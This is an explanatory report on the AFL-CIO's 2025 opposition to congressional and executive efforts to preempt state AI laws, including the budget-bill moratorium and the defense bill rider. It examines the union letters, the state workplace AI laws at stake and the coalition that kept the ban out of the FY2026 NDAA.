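# The AFL-CIO's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws in the FY2026 defense bill and by executive order

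## What was proposed, and what had the AFL-CIO done before November 2025?

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives tried to use the annual defense policy bill to stop states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump backed them, and his administration prepared an executive order with the same aim. The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, opposed both. States, rather than Congress, had written nearly all the existing rules on AI at work. The federation had fought a similar proposal a few months earlier during the federal budget debate, and the Senate had rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

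The AFL-CIO says it represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. These affiliates organize teachers, nurses, electricians, screen actors and many others. Each has its own leaders and can take its own positions, and they do not always agree on AI. Bloomberg Law reported in *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* that in 2026 the building trades championed data centers as a source of jobs, while about half a dozen leaders of other affiliates stood with Senator Bernie Sanders as he called for a halt to building them. The AFL-CIO also has a federation in each state that lobbies the state government, and a federal bar on state AI laws would have directly undone these federations' work.

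### Why the fight was in Congress

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute. If it doesn't, a court can still infer preemption because federal rules already fill the field or because a state law conflicts with them. In either case, judges look for what Congress intended. Congress had passed no general AI statute, so courts had little basis for inferring preemption, and opponents of the state laws needed Congress to write a clause.

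A president cannot enact a statute. Agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but that power also comes from statutes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation*, said that the order Trump signed in December 2025 lacks the force of law and depends on further action by agencies. The Constitution itself limits the states even when Congress has not acted. For example, a court can strike down a state law that unduly burdens interstate commerce, but this requires a lawsuit, which addresses only the laws it challenges.

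The budget-bill proposal was a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, with no federal rule to replace those laws. When Congress preempts state law, it often substitutes a rule of its own, which can be a minimum that states may exceed (a federal floor) or a limit that they may not (a federal ceiling).

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. The moratorium's backers therefore had reason to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass whatever else it contains. Members who dislike one clause of such a bill have to accept it or vote against everything else. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, is one such bill, and members often add unrelated measures to it (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement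 of AI laws*). The backers first tried to attach the moratorium to a different bill, Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" on taxes and spending, which moved under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its AI clause, reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems covered any process built on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces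 a human decision. That definition is broad enough to include much of the software that employers use to decide whom to hire, schedule, discipline or fire.

The moratorium had two exceptions. The first exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt, for instance by removing legal obstacles or streamlining permits, provided they put no special design, data, liability or similar requirement on AI. Such a requirement was allowed if it came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated AI like any other system doing the same job. The bill joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, this exception covered even a general law only if its main purpose was to promote AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, nonetheless read the bill as sparing generally applicable laws. The second exception, added late, exempted any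 provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

Jody Calemine, the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, wrote to House members in May on behalf of all 63 affiliates. In the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, Calemine dismissed the first exception as too narrow to save any real safeguard. Calemine argued that the second, which covered criminal provisions, would force states to make an AI problem a crime in order to deal with it. Calemine warned that ordinary people would lose rights they could enforce themselves and would have to depend on prosecutors, while states would have a "sledgehammer" as their only tool.

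This is a good argument about rules written specifically for AI, which are usually enforced through fines or civil suits. But Calemine applied it to "any problem at all" with AI use. If courts had read the first exception as broadly as Americans for Responsible Innovation did, ordinary civil rights and consumer law would have stayed in force even without criminal penalties.

In the rest of the letter, Calemine argued that states should remain free to regulate AI. All 50 had introduced AI legislation or regulations, and around 40 had passed legislation, often with votes from both parties. Calemine presented these efforts as a response to existing harms: secret algorithms that decide nurses' schedules and patient assignments, employers who monitor warehouse workers even in bathrooms, and hiring software that excludes whole groups of people. Calemine also warned that the ban applied to state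 safety rules for automated systems in public transit.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own version on 5 June. It had no exception for criminal penalties, and states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money from a fund that Insurance Journal (2025) put at $42 billion. The tie to spending mattered because the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions extraneous to the budget out of reconciliation bills. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian found that the moratorium could stay in, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). A later revision limited the funding at risk to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium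 Amendment Does Nothing* that the commerce secretary could still make a state take the new money, and the moratorium with it, by withholding approval of its broadband plan.

The criminal exception was gone, so the federation dropped its objection to it. The letter that the AFL-CIO (2025) sent to senators on 18 June otherwise kept most of the May text, and other labor organizations now signed it too. The AFL-CIO's announcement gives their number as 32, which matches the signatures on the letter. *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, from the federation's Transportation Trades Department, lists 29. It leaves out Actors' Equity, the Communications Workers of America and the Iron Workers, perhaps because those three signed late. Three of the 32 are departments of the AFL-CIO, so fewer than half of its 63 affiliates signed in their own names. Those that signed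 included the electricians, ironworkers and boilermakers, whose trades stand to gain work from AI construction.

A public campaign followed. On 26 June The Stand, a labor news site in Washington state, shared an AFL-CIO form and a telephone line that connected callers to their senators (*Senate*, 2025). Two days later the AFL-CIO (2025) urged senators to reject the whole budget bill, devoting one paragraph to AI and much more space to cuts to health care and food aid. Removing the moratorium would not have won the federation's support for the rest of the bill. The federation did not mention the broadband condition in any of its June letters. It described the measure as a plain ban, which was accurate for the House text, but the effect of the Senate text would have depended on how many states could afford to refuse the money.

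### Why the federation called the compromise worse

On Sunday 29 June Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and a critic of the moratorium, announced a deal with Cruz. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing certain kinds of general law, including laws on child online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Tennessee had passed a law of this last kind to protect recording artists. The list also included "a body of common law", the law that judges have built up case by case and under which people sue for negligence or fraud. The exempt laws could not, however, place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

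The AFL-CIO asked senators to vote against the deal. Calemine (2025), writing on 30 June, granted that five years was shorter than ten but called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect. Under it, even long-standing common law would be unenforceable against an AI company that could show an undue burden. A victim of fraud or invasion of privacy by an AI system could lose a right to sue that predates any AI law. Calemine asked senators to vote instead for an amendment from Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, that would strike the moratorium from the bill.

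The R Street Institute, which supported the deal, read the same words differently. It argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the bill already exempted general laws, including common law, and that the amendment only named some examples. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) agreed with the federation on the main point, that general laws had been exempt outright and would now be exempt only if they passed a burden test. They thought the test applied to every item in the list before it, including the Tennessee law that Blackburn wanted to save, because a comma separates the test from the list. They were less worried than Calemine about common law, since such a general body of law is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately.

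The letter was right that the amendment added a hurdle, but it probably overstated how often that hurdle would defeat common-law claims. However, the wording was "undue or disproportionate", so a company facing a large negligence claim could at least have argued that the burden was undue. Arnold and Bullock expected much litigation over the phrase. A preliminary dispute over whether state law applies can be enough to end the case of a worker with a modest claim.

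The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn abandoned it after objections to the burden language (Axios, 2025) and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). It was formally separate from the Cantwell-Markey amendment that the AFL-CIO had endorsed, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes the two as the same.

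Labor's influence on this result is hard to judge. The opposition also included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose views carried more weight with Republican senators than a union letter would. Cruz did name a teachers union leader, along with China and the governor of California, among those who "hated the moratorium", PBS News reported, but he then voted to strike it himself. Opposition to preemption was also weaker than the 99-to-1 vote suggests, because the moratorium's sponsor had already given up and voting for it could achieve nothing.

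### A plan built on state law

In July, after the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, the AFL-CIO set up a task force of state federations, co-chaired by Lorena Gonzalez of the California Federation of Labor Unions and Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO. The task force planned to help unions bargain over AI and to draft model bills for state legislators, drawing on laws and proposals in places such as California and Massachusetts. Gonzalez said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025) that once the moratorium was out, "there was an urgency" about preparing other states to act. In the same article, Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that represents the tech industry's side, said that union limits on AI would slow wage and economic growth, and that labor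 should press Congress for better help for displaced workers.

On 15 October the federation added the Workers First Initiative on AI, a set of principles backed by a program of education and mobilization. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight priorities, starting with collective bargaining over new technology. They include human review of automated decisions and a worker's right to appeal such decisions about pay, scheduling, discipline, hiring and firing. The federation also wanted consent before employers collect workers' data, advance notice of job losses, and financial penalties large enough to deter harmful uses.

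As a counterpoint, Axios cited a Yale Budget Lab finding in *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* that AI had caused no clear disruption to the labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. The finding was a fair response to forecasts of mass layoffs, but it has little bearing on surveillance or automated discipline, which can harm people who keep their jobs.

The principles leave open whether Congress or the states should write the rules, but in practice the task force's work pointed to the states. The AFL-CIO announced that it would combine the initiative with the task force's work on state and local policy. Because Congress had no comparable law in prospect, the principles could become binding soonest in the states. A state law requiring human review, as the principles demanded, would have conflicted with the moratorium the House had passed in May. The federation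 therefore had more to lose from preemption by the autumn of 2025 than it had in the spring.

### The return of the moratorium

On Monday 17 November, House majority leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told the newsletter Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The bill was then in final negotiations between the House and Senate (Mitchell, 2025, *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges*). Trump endorsed the idea on Truth Social the next evening, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and telling Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill. His backing was the main difference between this attempt and the first one that summer. He had made no direct public statement on the moratorium during the summer fight, according to IAPP's *Renewed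 push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

A draft executive order that leaked on 19 November would have directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The task force would have challenged laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *State AI Laws to Be Targeted in Trump Executive Order* (2025). The draft would also have restricted federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws and directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to work on federal standards and on the reach of existing federal law. A White House official called talk of the order speculation until an official announcement. The draft used only powers that a president has alone, which are to sue, withhold some money and direct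 agencies, so only the NDAA clause could have suspended the state laws all at once.

Nobody published that clause. Neither the House nor the Senate had included AI preemption in the defense bill it passed, and Scalise released no text and no outline of the ban's scope or length, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Cruz and Scalise showed language to colleagues around the Capitol, but Adams (2025) reported on 2 December that its exact wording was still unknown. That same day, Scalise told reporters that the measure's supporters were considering other options (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise*, 2025). When the AFL-CIO wrote to Congress on 20 November, the public did not know how long the new ban would last, which state laws it would spare, or whether any federal rule would replace the laws it blocked.

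## What did the AFL-CIO tell Congress, and which state worker protections were at stake?

On 20 November 2025, three days after Scalise revealed the plan, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to House members on behalf of 64 affiliates, urging them to oppose any addition to the NDAA that would "ban or curtail" state rules on AI (AFL-CIO, 2025). Shuler had no text to work from, so she argued against preemption in general, whereas Calemine had criticized particular clauses in May and June.

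Shuler did not mention the draft executive order, which had leaked the day before. The omission made sense because House members could vote on the NDAA but not on an executive order. The federation had written to both chambers earlier in the year, but it does not seem to have published a Senate version of this letter.

### How well the letter's claims hold up

Shuler began with the Senate's 99-to-1 vote and called it outrageous that "Big Tech" wanted Congress to reopen the question within months. But she was writing to the House, which had passed the moratorium in May. For House members, the vote was mainly a sign that the clause could cause trouble for the defense bill in the Senate.

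As evidence of public opinion, Shuler cited recent state and local elections and a Gallup poll from September 2025. She did not name an election in which AI was the deciding issue. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of US adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for rules was high in both parties, at 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

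Shuler quoted the result accurately, but it supports only part of her case. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep or distinguish state rules from federal ones, so someone who wanted a single federal standard, as Trump said he did, could have given the same answer as the 80%. The poll is good evidence against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state law, but it is weak evidence that states should write the rules and no evidence about workplace rules in particular. An email to supporters, apparently also from the AFL-CIO, overstated the finding by saying that 80% wanted "strong" government rules.

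She next claimed, as Calemine had, that around 40 states had passed AI legislation, which is about right. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, counted 38 states that had adopted around 100 measures in 2025 alone, but few of these concerned work. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, has a broader count of 136 AI laws for the year. Nearly half (65) dealt with deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people. Only 26 put duties on private companies that build or use AI, and none of those was written specifically for hiring, discipline or firing. The closest was a general Texas ban on unlawful discrimination with AI, under which a discriminatory result is not enough to prove intent.

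*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, reached a similar result with a narrower count. It counted 20 bills with direct effects on industry that state legislatures had passed that year. Its supplement classed only one as an employment bill, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor vetoed.

The number rises a little if it includes laws that reserve certain jobs for people. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists an Illinois law that forbids replacing a community college course's main instructor with AI. Oregon passed a law to stop AI systems from using the title of nurse, with the support of the state's nurses' union, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Unions care about such laws, but the laws don't help a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to decide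 whom to fire. Shuler never said that most of the state laws were about work, but a House member could easily have concluded that around 40 states had protected workers from AI.

Her claim that the federal government was failing to produce meaningful rules had better support. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills that were still proposals in January 2026. One would require certain companies to report on personnel decisions affected by AI, and the other would require human oversight and disclosure when employers use AI in employment decisions. According to the CHRO Association's *AI Regulatory Report*, the White House's own AI plan did not include any regulation of AI at work.

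But Shuler went too far when she wrote that preemption would let AI companies operate "without meaningful oversight or enforceable safeguards." Federal law already forbids job discrimination, whether by a manager or a program, and a bar on state laws would not have changed that. It would have been fairer to say that these older laws are hard to use against software. Gluck and colleagues noted that most experts think existing law applies to AI, but that there is a gap in how it works in practice. Steffens and Sanders (2025), in *How Banning State Regulation of AI Harms Workers*, a brief from two labor-friendly policy groups, added that the Trump administration had weakened federal enforcement against discrimination. If so, workers needed state law more than the federal statutes alone would suggest.

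### What state law required of employers

Shuler's final claim was that preemption would roll back "critical protections already enacted", but she did not name any. Illinois and Colorado had the two state laws that dealt most directly with automated hiring and firing. Neither law had taken effect when she wrote, and a moratorium would have stopped them from doing so.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. It covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and other terms of employment, and it applies even to very small employers. Employers may not use AI that has the effect, even unintentionally, of discriminating against groups protected by the state's Human Rights Act, or use zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. They must give notice that they use AI for these employment decisions, but the act left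 the timing and form of the notice to a state agency. The act has no enforcement scheme of its own, as SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* points out, so workers must rely on existing procedures for discrimination complaints.

Colorado's more ambitious law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), regulates AI in "consequential" decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. An employer that used AI as a substantial factor in such a decision had to tell the person affected. According to JD Supra's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205*, the employer also had to disclose the main reasons for the decision, how far the AI contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal. Employers also had to run a risk management program and assess the system's impact, although some with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from those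 duties.

Colorado's AI law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after legislators failed to agree on amendments, the state delayed it until 30 June 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). In 2026, the state cut the law back and delayed it again (Argento, Gordon and Wang, *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*).

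Two other state laws matter to particular groups of union members. In February 2025, New York enacted a law on the state government's use of AI. According to Steptoe's summary, it requires disclosure of automated employment tools and bars AI from affecting workers' rights under an existing union contract. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) lists Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security) among laws on performers' likenesses. The act, in force since July 2024, lets people take action over unauthorized imitations of their voice or likeness. It applies to anyone who uses a replica, including a studio or record label that employs the performer.

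Suppose screening software rejects a woman for a warehouse job because it gives low scores to applicants from her zip code, where most residents are Black. Without a state AI law, the employer usually has no duty to tell her that software was involved. She could still bring a discrimination claim under general law, but she would first have to suspect bias and then find evidence of how the software scored applicants.

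In Illinois, from January 2026, the rejected applicant should learn that the employer used AI. The notice clause refers to "an employee", but The National Law Review (2026) reads it as covering job applicants too. The state's rule on zip codes would also give her a more direct claim. In Colorado, under the law as it stood in November 2025, she would also get the reasons for her rejection and a chance to appeal. These would help her even without discrimination, for instance if the software had confused her work history with someone else's.

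Neither the Illinois act nor Colorado's law would guarantee the applicant the job. If she were hired and later fired because software rated her as slow, the Illinois act would give her a claim only if the ratings put a protected group at a disadvantage. Colorado's law would entitle her to reasons and an appeal either way.

The effect of a federal clause on these protections depended on its wording, which had not been published. Under the House text from May, Colorado's law would almost certainly have become unenforceable because it specifically regulates automated decisions. Illinois's AI provisions would probably have become unenforceable too. The state's general ban on job discrimination might have survived. In that case, the woman in the example would still have had an ordinary discrimination claim, but not the protection of the notice requirement or the zip code rule. The June compromise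 between Blackburn and Cruz might have spared Tennessee's law. A clause limited to the companies that build the most powerful models would not have affected any of the four laws.

Shuler predicted that work in "the vast majority of states" would stop. That prediction fits a clause as broad as the House text, and the fear was reasonable because the House had passed no other version. But the letter presented the stoppage as the result of any preemption.

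### The veto in California

Even without federal preemption, states could still decline to protect workers. On 13 October 2025, five weeks before Shuler's letter, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7), which the California Federation of Labor Unions, led by Gonzalez, had backed. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), the bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers and required human input. It would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion.

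Newsom, a Democrat, said he shared the concern about misuse but thought the bill too broad. He objected in part to its notice rules, which would have made employers disclose even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"* (2025). This is a fair criticism of the notice rules, but it is not an argument against human review before a worker is fired. Newsom also said that rules from the state's privacy agency would "partially" cover some of the same uses. In the draft that Gluck and colleagues summarized, those rules gave people notice of significant automated decisions and rights to opt out or appeal. California workers were therefore left with some protections, but not the specific limits on discipline and firing that the unions had asked for.

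In March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, also vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination, as LexisNexis' *States Passing Laws to Prevent AI Discrimination in Workplace* (2025) reports. Together with Colorado's delay, the California and Virginia vetoes weaken the letter's picture of states rushing to protect workers where Congress would not. They do not undercut its request, though. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) says California's legislature could pass a narrower bill the next year, and a broad moratorium would have made such a bill pointless.

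### The case for one national rule

Employers objected above all to the cost of following different rules in different states. In its *GR State Policy Update* (2026), the wholesalers' trade association NAW welcomed Trump's later executive order as a step toward a federal policy with fewer "inconsistent" requirements. Illinois looks at whether a hiring tool has a discriminatory effect, Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination, and Colorado sought to require explanations, appeals and paperwork. A company that hires in all three has to run separate procedures or apply the strictest rule everywhere.

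Some of the rules would have been expensive even on their own. The employment law firm Littler warned in *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* that appeals from rejected applicants could overwhelm a company's hiring process and cancel out the time the software saved. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also worried about the cost to businesses and state and local government.

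The unions answered that states had to act because Congress hadn't. Steffens and Sanders agreed that Congress should set national standards, but they wanted states to be free to legislate until it did, and thought Congress could learn from the results. They also denied that companies needed "a deregulated landscape" to succeed with AI.

This is a strong reply to a moratorium, which would have lowered employers' costs by removing the protections. The unions' case is also stronger because the patchwork of state hiring laws was still mostly a forecast. At least 20 states had considered bills on AI discrimination at work in 2025, but the two main state laws had not yet taken effect. The reply is weaker against a federal law that overrode state rules but gave every worker in the country notice and an appeal. Some workers would gain, since most states had no such law. Shuler ruled out such a law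 in her letter by opposing "any federal preemption provisions".

Supporters of preemption also argued that state rules would hold back American AI companies and help China catch up. Trump wrote in his post of 18 November, quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), that "overregulation by the States" threatened a source of economic growth. Shuler did not discuss China or national security, which was a gap in a letter about a defense bill. The longshore workers' union, ILWU (2025), had told Congress the day before that there was "no national security justification" for putting the measure in the NDAA.

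The Gallup poll suggests that the public wanted both rules and an American lead in AI. Vigers and Lall found that 80% preferred rules to speed and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The China argument applies much better to some state laws than to others. A state law that slowed the training or release of a leading model could conceivably affect the race, but it is hard to see how China would gain from an Illinois employer having to tell applicants that software had read their applications.

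The argument about wages targeted unions more directly. Atkinson, the think tank president, told The Washington Post that summer, in the story The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that progress often comes from "worker-replacing technologies", even though they eliminate some jobs, such as elevator operator. On this view, unions that slow the adoption of AI also slow the productivity growth that eventually raises pay. The president of the US Chamber of Commerce had made a more optimistic version of the case in 2023, saying that AI promised to boost "economic opportunity and incomes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Keep Pressure on Statehouses to Regulate AI, Protect Jobs* (2023).

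Shuler answered at the time that AI could increase prosperity, but only if workers were at the center of its design and the rules for it. Steffens and Sanders gave a more concrete reason for doubting that workers would share in the gains: employers already use algorithms to work out the lowest pay each person will accept for each task. Higher productivity would do little for workers paid this way.

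Atkinson's argument is persuasive against some of what unions wanted from the states. In Massachusetts, for example, the Teamsters, who are not part of the AFL-CIO, backed a bill to require a human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle. That would preserve jobs but give up much of the technology's savings. The Illinois and Colorado laws, however, let employers automate as much as they like if they tell people about it. Employers must also avoid discrimination in Illinois and hear appeals in Colorado. These requirements cost something, but they would probably have little effect on wage growth.

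## Who else opposed the measure, and why was it left out of the defense bill?

Thirty-two labor organizations signed the AFL-CIO's letter to senators in June 2025, but in November Shuler signed alone. Several AFL-CIO affiliates signed the main joint letters that other opponents sent to Congress, but the federation itself did not, and it worked separately from the other opponents.

### Unions and advocacy groups

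About 250 organizations signed the largest joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). It went to congressional leaders on 19 November, the day before Shuler wrote. Most signers were civil rights, consumer, child safety and environmental groups. At least eight AFL-CIO affiliates also signed, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The national federation does not seem to have explained why it did not sign. It probably did not disagree with the joint letter, since its own letter made many of the same points and cited the same Gallup poll.

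The signers' best argument, which Shuler had not made, was that a federal bar could weaken even the general laws it spared. State regulators could hardly enforce negligence or discrimination law against an AI system if they could not find out how it worked, and preemption would remove the rules that let them find out. A job applicant rejected by software would face the same problem in a lawsuit. But the signers had no text to go on, and they went too far in predicting that companies would escape responsibility even for deliberate harm.

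Two large unions outside the AFL-CIO ran their own campaigns. The longshore union ILWU, which left the federation in 2013, wrote to the chairs and senior Democrats of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, who were negotiating the compromise text. That made its letter better targeted than Shuler's, which went to House members who could only vote on the finished bill. The ILWU rejected even a short moratorium and objected to adding such a large measure in the last days of negotiations, without open debate.

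The Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, asked supporters to email their members of Congress. Their *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab* warned that the measure would end the union's work in state legislatures on self-driving vehicles, surveillance and hiring software. It also said that the Teamsters "got" the summer moratorium removed, but Republican governors and attorneys general had also worked for that vote.

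### State officials and Democrats

State attorneys general had a direct interest because they enforce many of the laws at issue. On 25 November, attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories urged congressional leaders to reject a moratorium, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. The signers included the attorney general of Louisiana, Scalise's state. They defended state laws on deepfakes, scam calls, deceptive practices and software that sets rents. None of their main examples was a law on hiring or firing.

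A day earlier, state legislators from 43 states had also sent a letter. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts more than 290 signers, although its party figures (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) add up to 280. On either count, more than a third were Republicans. The leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, a Democrat from Illinois and a Republican from Montana, also objected. They called for "partnership, not preemption" in a statement reported by S&P Global (2025), and they opposed preemption by executive action as well as by statute.

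On 20 November, Markey and Warren (2025) asked fellow Senate Democrats to oppose any version of the NDAA that contained the moratorium. Republicans could not reach 60 votes alone, so a united Democratic caucus could have stopped the whole defense bill. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that Brian Schatz of Hawaii had already called the measure "a poison pill" and promised that "we will block it".

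In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the bill. About 80 House Democrats signed a letter on 26 November against both the NDAA measure and the draft executive order (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They challenged the supposed burden of state rules by pointing out that Anthropic had endorsed California's new safety law for the largest AI developers, and that OpenAI and Meta had both said favorable things about it. This is good evidence that companies could live with that law, but weak evidence about Colorado's much more demanding rules for employers.

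Not all of these Democrats shared Shuler's opposition to all preemption. Schatz said that it "would be one thing" to set a federal standard that overrode the states. According to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*, he objected to this measure because it would stop states from regulating AI while Congress had no rules of its own.

### Republican dissent

Republican opponents talked mostly about states' rights and children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argued that the ban would stop states from acting against deepfake pornography and the online tracking of children. In an interview quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), he added that most of the states taking such action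 were Republican.

Ron DeSantis of Florida was the most outspoken opponent among governors. He said a moratorium would prevent Florida from protecting "individuals, children and families", and he proposed a state "AI Bill of Rights" on 4 December. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had opposed the summer moratorium just as firmly, but when Adams asked about its return, her office praised Trump's leadership on AI and made a general promise to protect Americans. The Washington Stand still counted her among the opponents.

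Republicans on the defense committees mattered more, because those committees were writing the final bill. Several senior Republicans publicly disagreed with their own president on the measure that same week, although Shuler had claimed in the AFL-CIO letter that pressure from Big Tech left many members of Congress afraid to speak publicly about AI safety. Rob Wittman of Virginia, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters on 20 November, "I think that's going to be out". He disliked the patchwork of state laws but did not want to remove them without a "thoughtful framework" to replace them. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who sat on the Senate committee, said that states did a good job of addressing local concerns and that Congress could borrow some of their ideas.

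The House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers of Alabama, objected to the procedure. He said negotiators customarily add unrelated measures to the NDAA only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agree, meaning the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. Rogers understood that the four did not agree on this measure and said he would oppose adding it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. One of the four was presumably Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who had led the fight against the summer moratorium. If negotiators followed the custom, her objection alone was enough to keep the measure out of the bill.

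### From early doubts to the final votes

White House officials kept pushing for the measure through the Thanksgiving break. Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the dispute stop the defense bill from passing. The next day Senate majority leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in", and Rogers said the measure had lost momentum and lacked support.

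Scalise then confirmed that the measure had been left out. He told reporters that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit" because it was "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on" (Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer*). He also said that Republican leaders were looking for other places to put it, so opponents had reason to keep objecting.

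On 3 December the AFT, the transport workers' union and Working Partnerships USA, a California labor and community group, wrote to congressional leaders urging them to keep preemption out of the NDAA and "any other must-pass bills". The two unions belong to the AFL-CIO, but the federation did not sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, which dealt more with job losses than Shuler's had. It said port automation had eliminated hundreds of longshore jobs and cited predictions that AI could eliminate tens of millions of American jobs within a decade. Those predictions are much less certain than the port losses, and few of the state laws at risk would have prevented job cuts. A group of House members also wrote a letter on 3 December, warning that a moratorium in the NDAA or another unrelated bill would wipe out state protections for women and girls (Office of Rep. Ross,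 2025).

The House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text on the night of Sunday 7 December. It ran to more than 3,000 pages and contained no ban on state AI laws, MeriTalk reported. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) gives the release date as 8 December.

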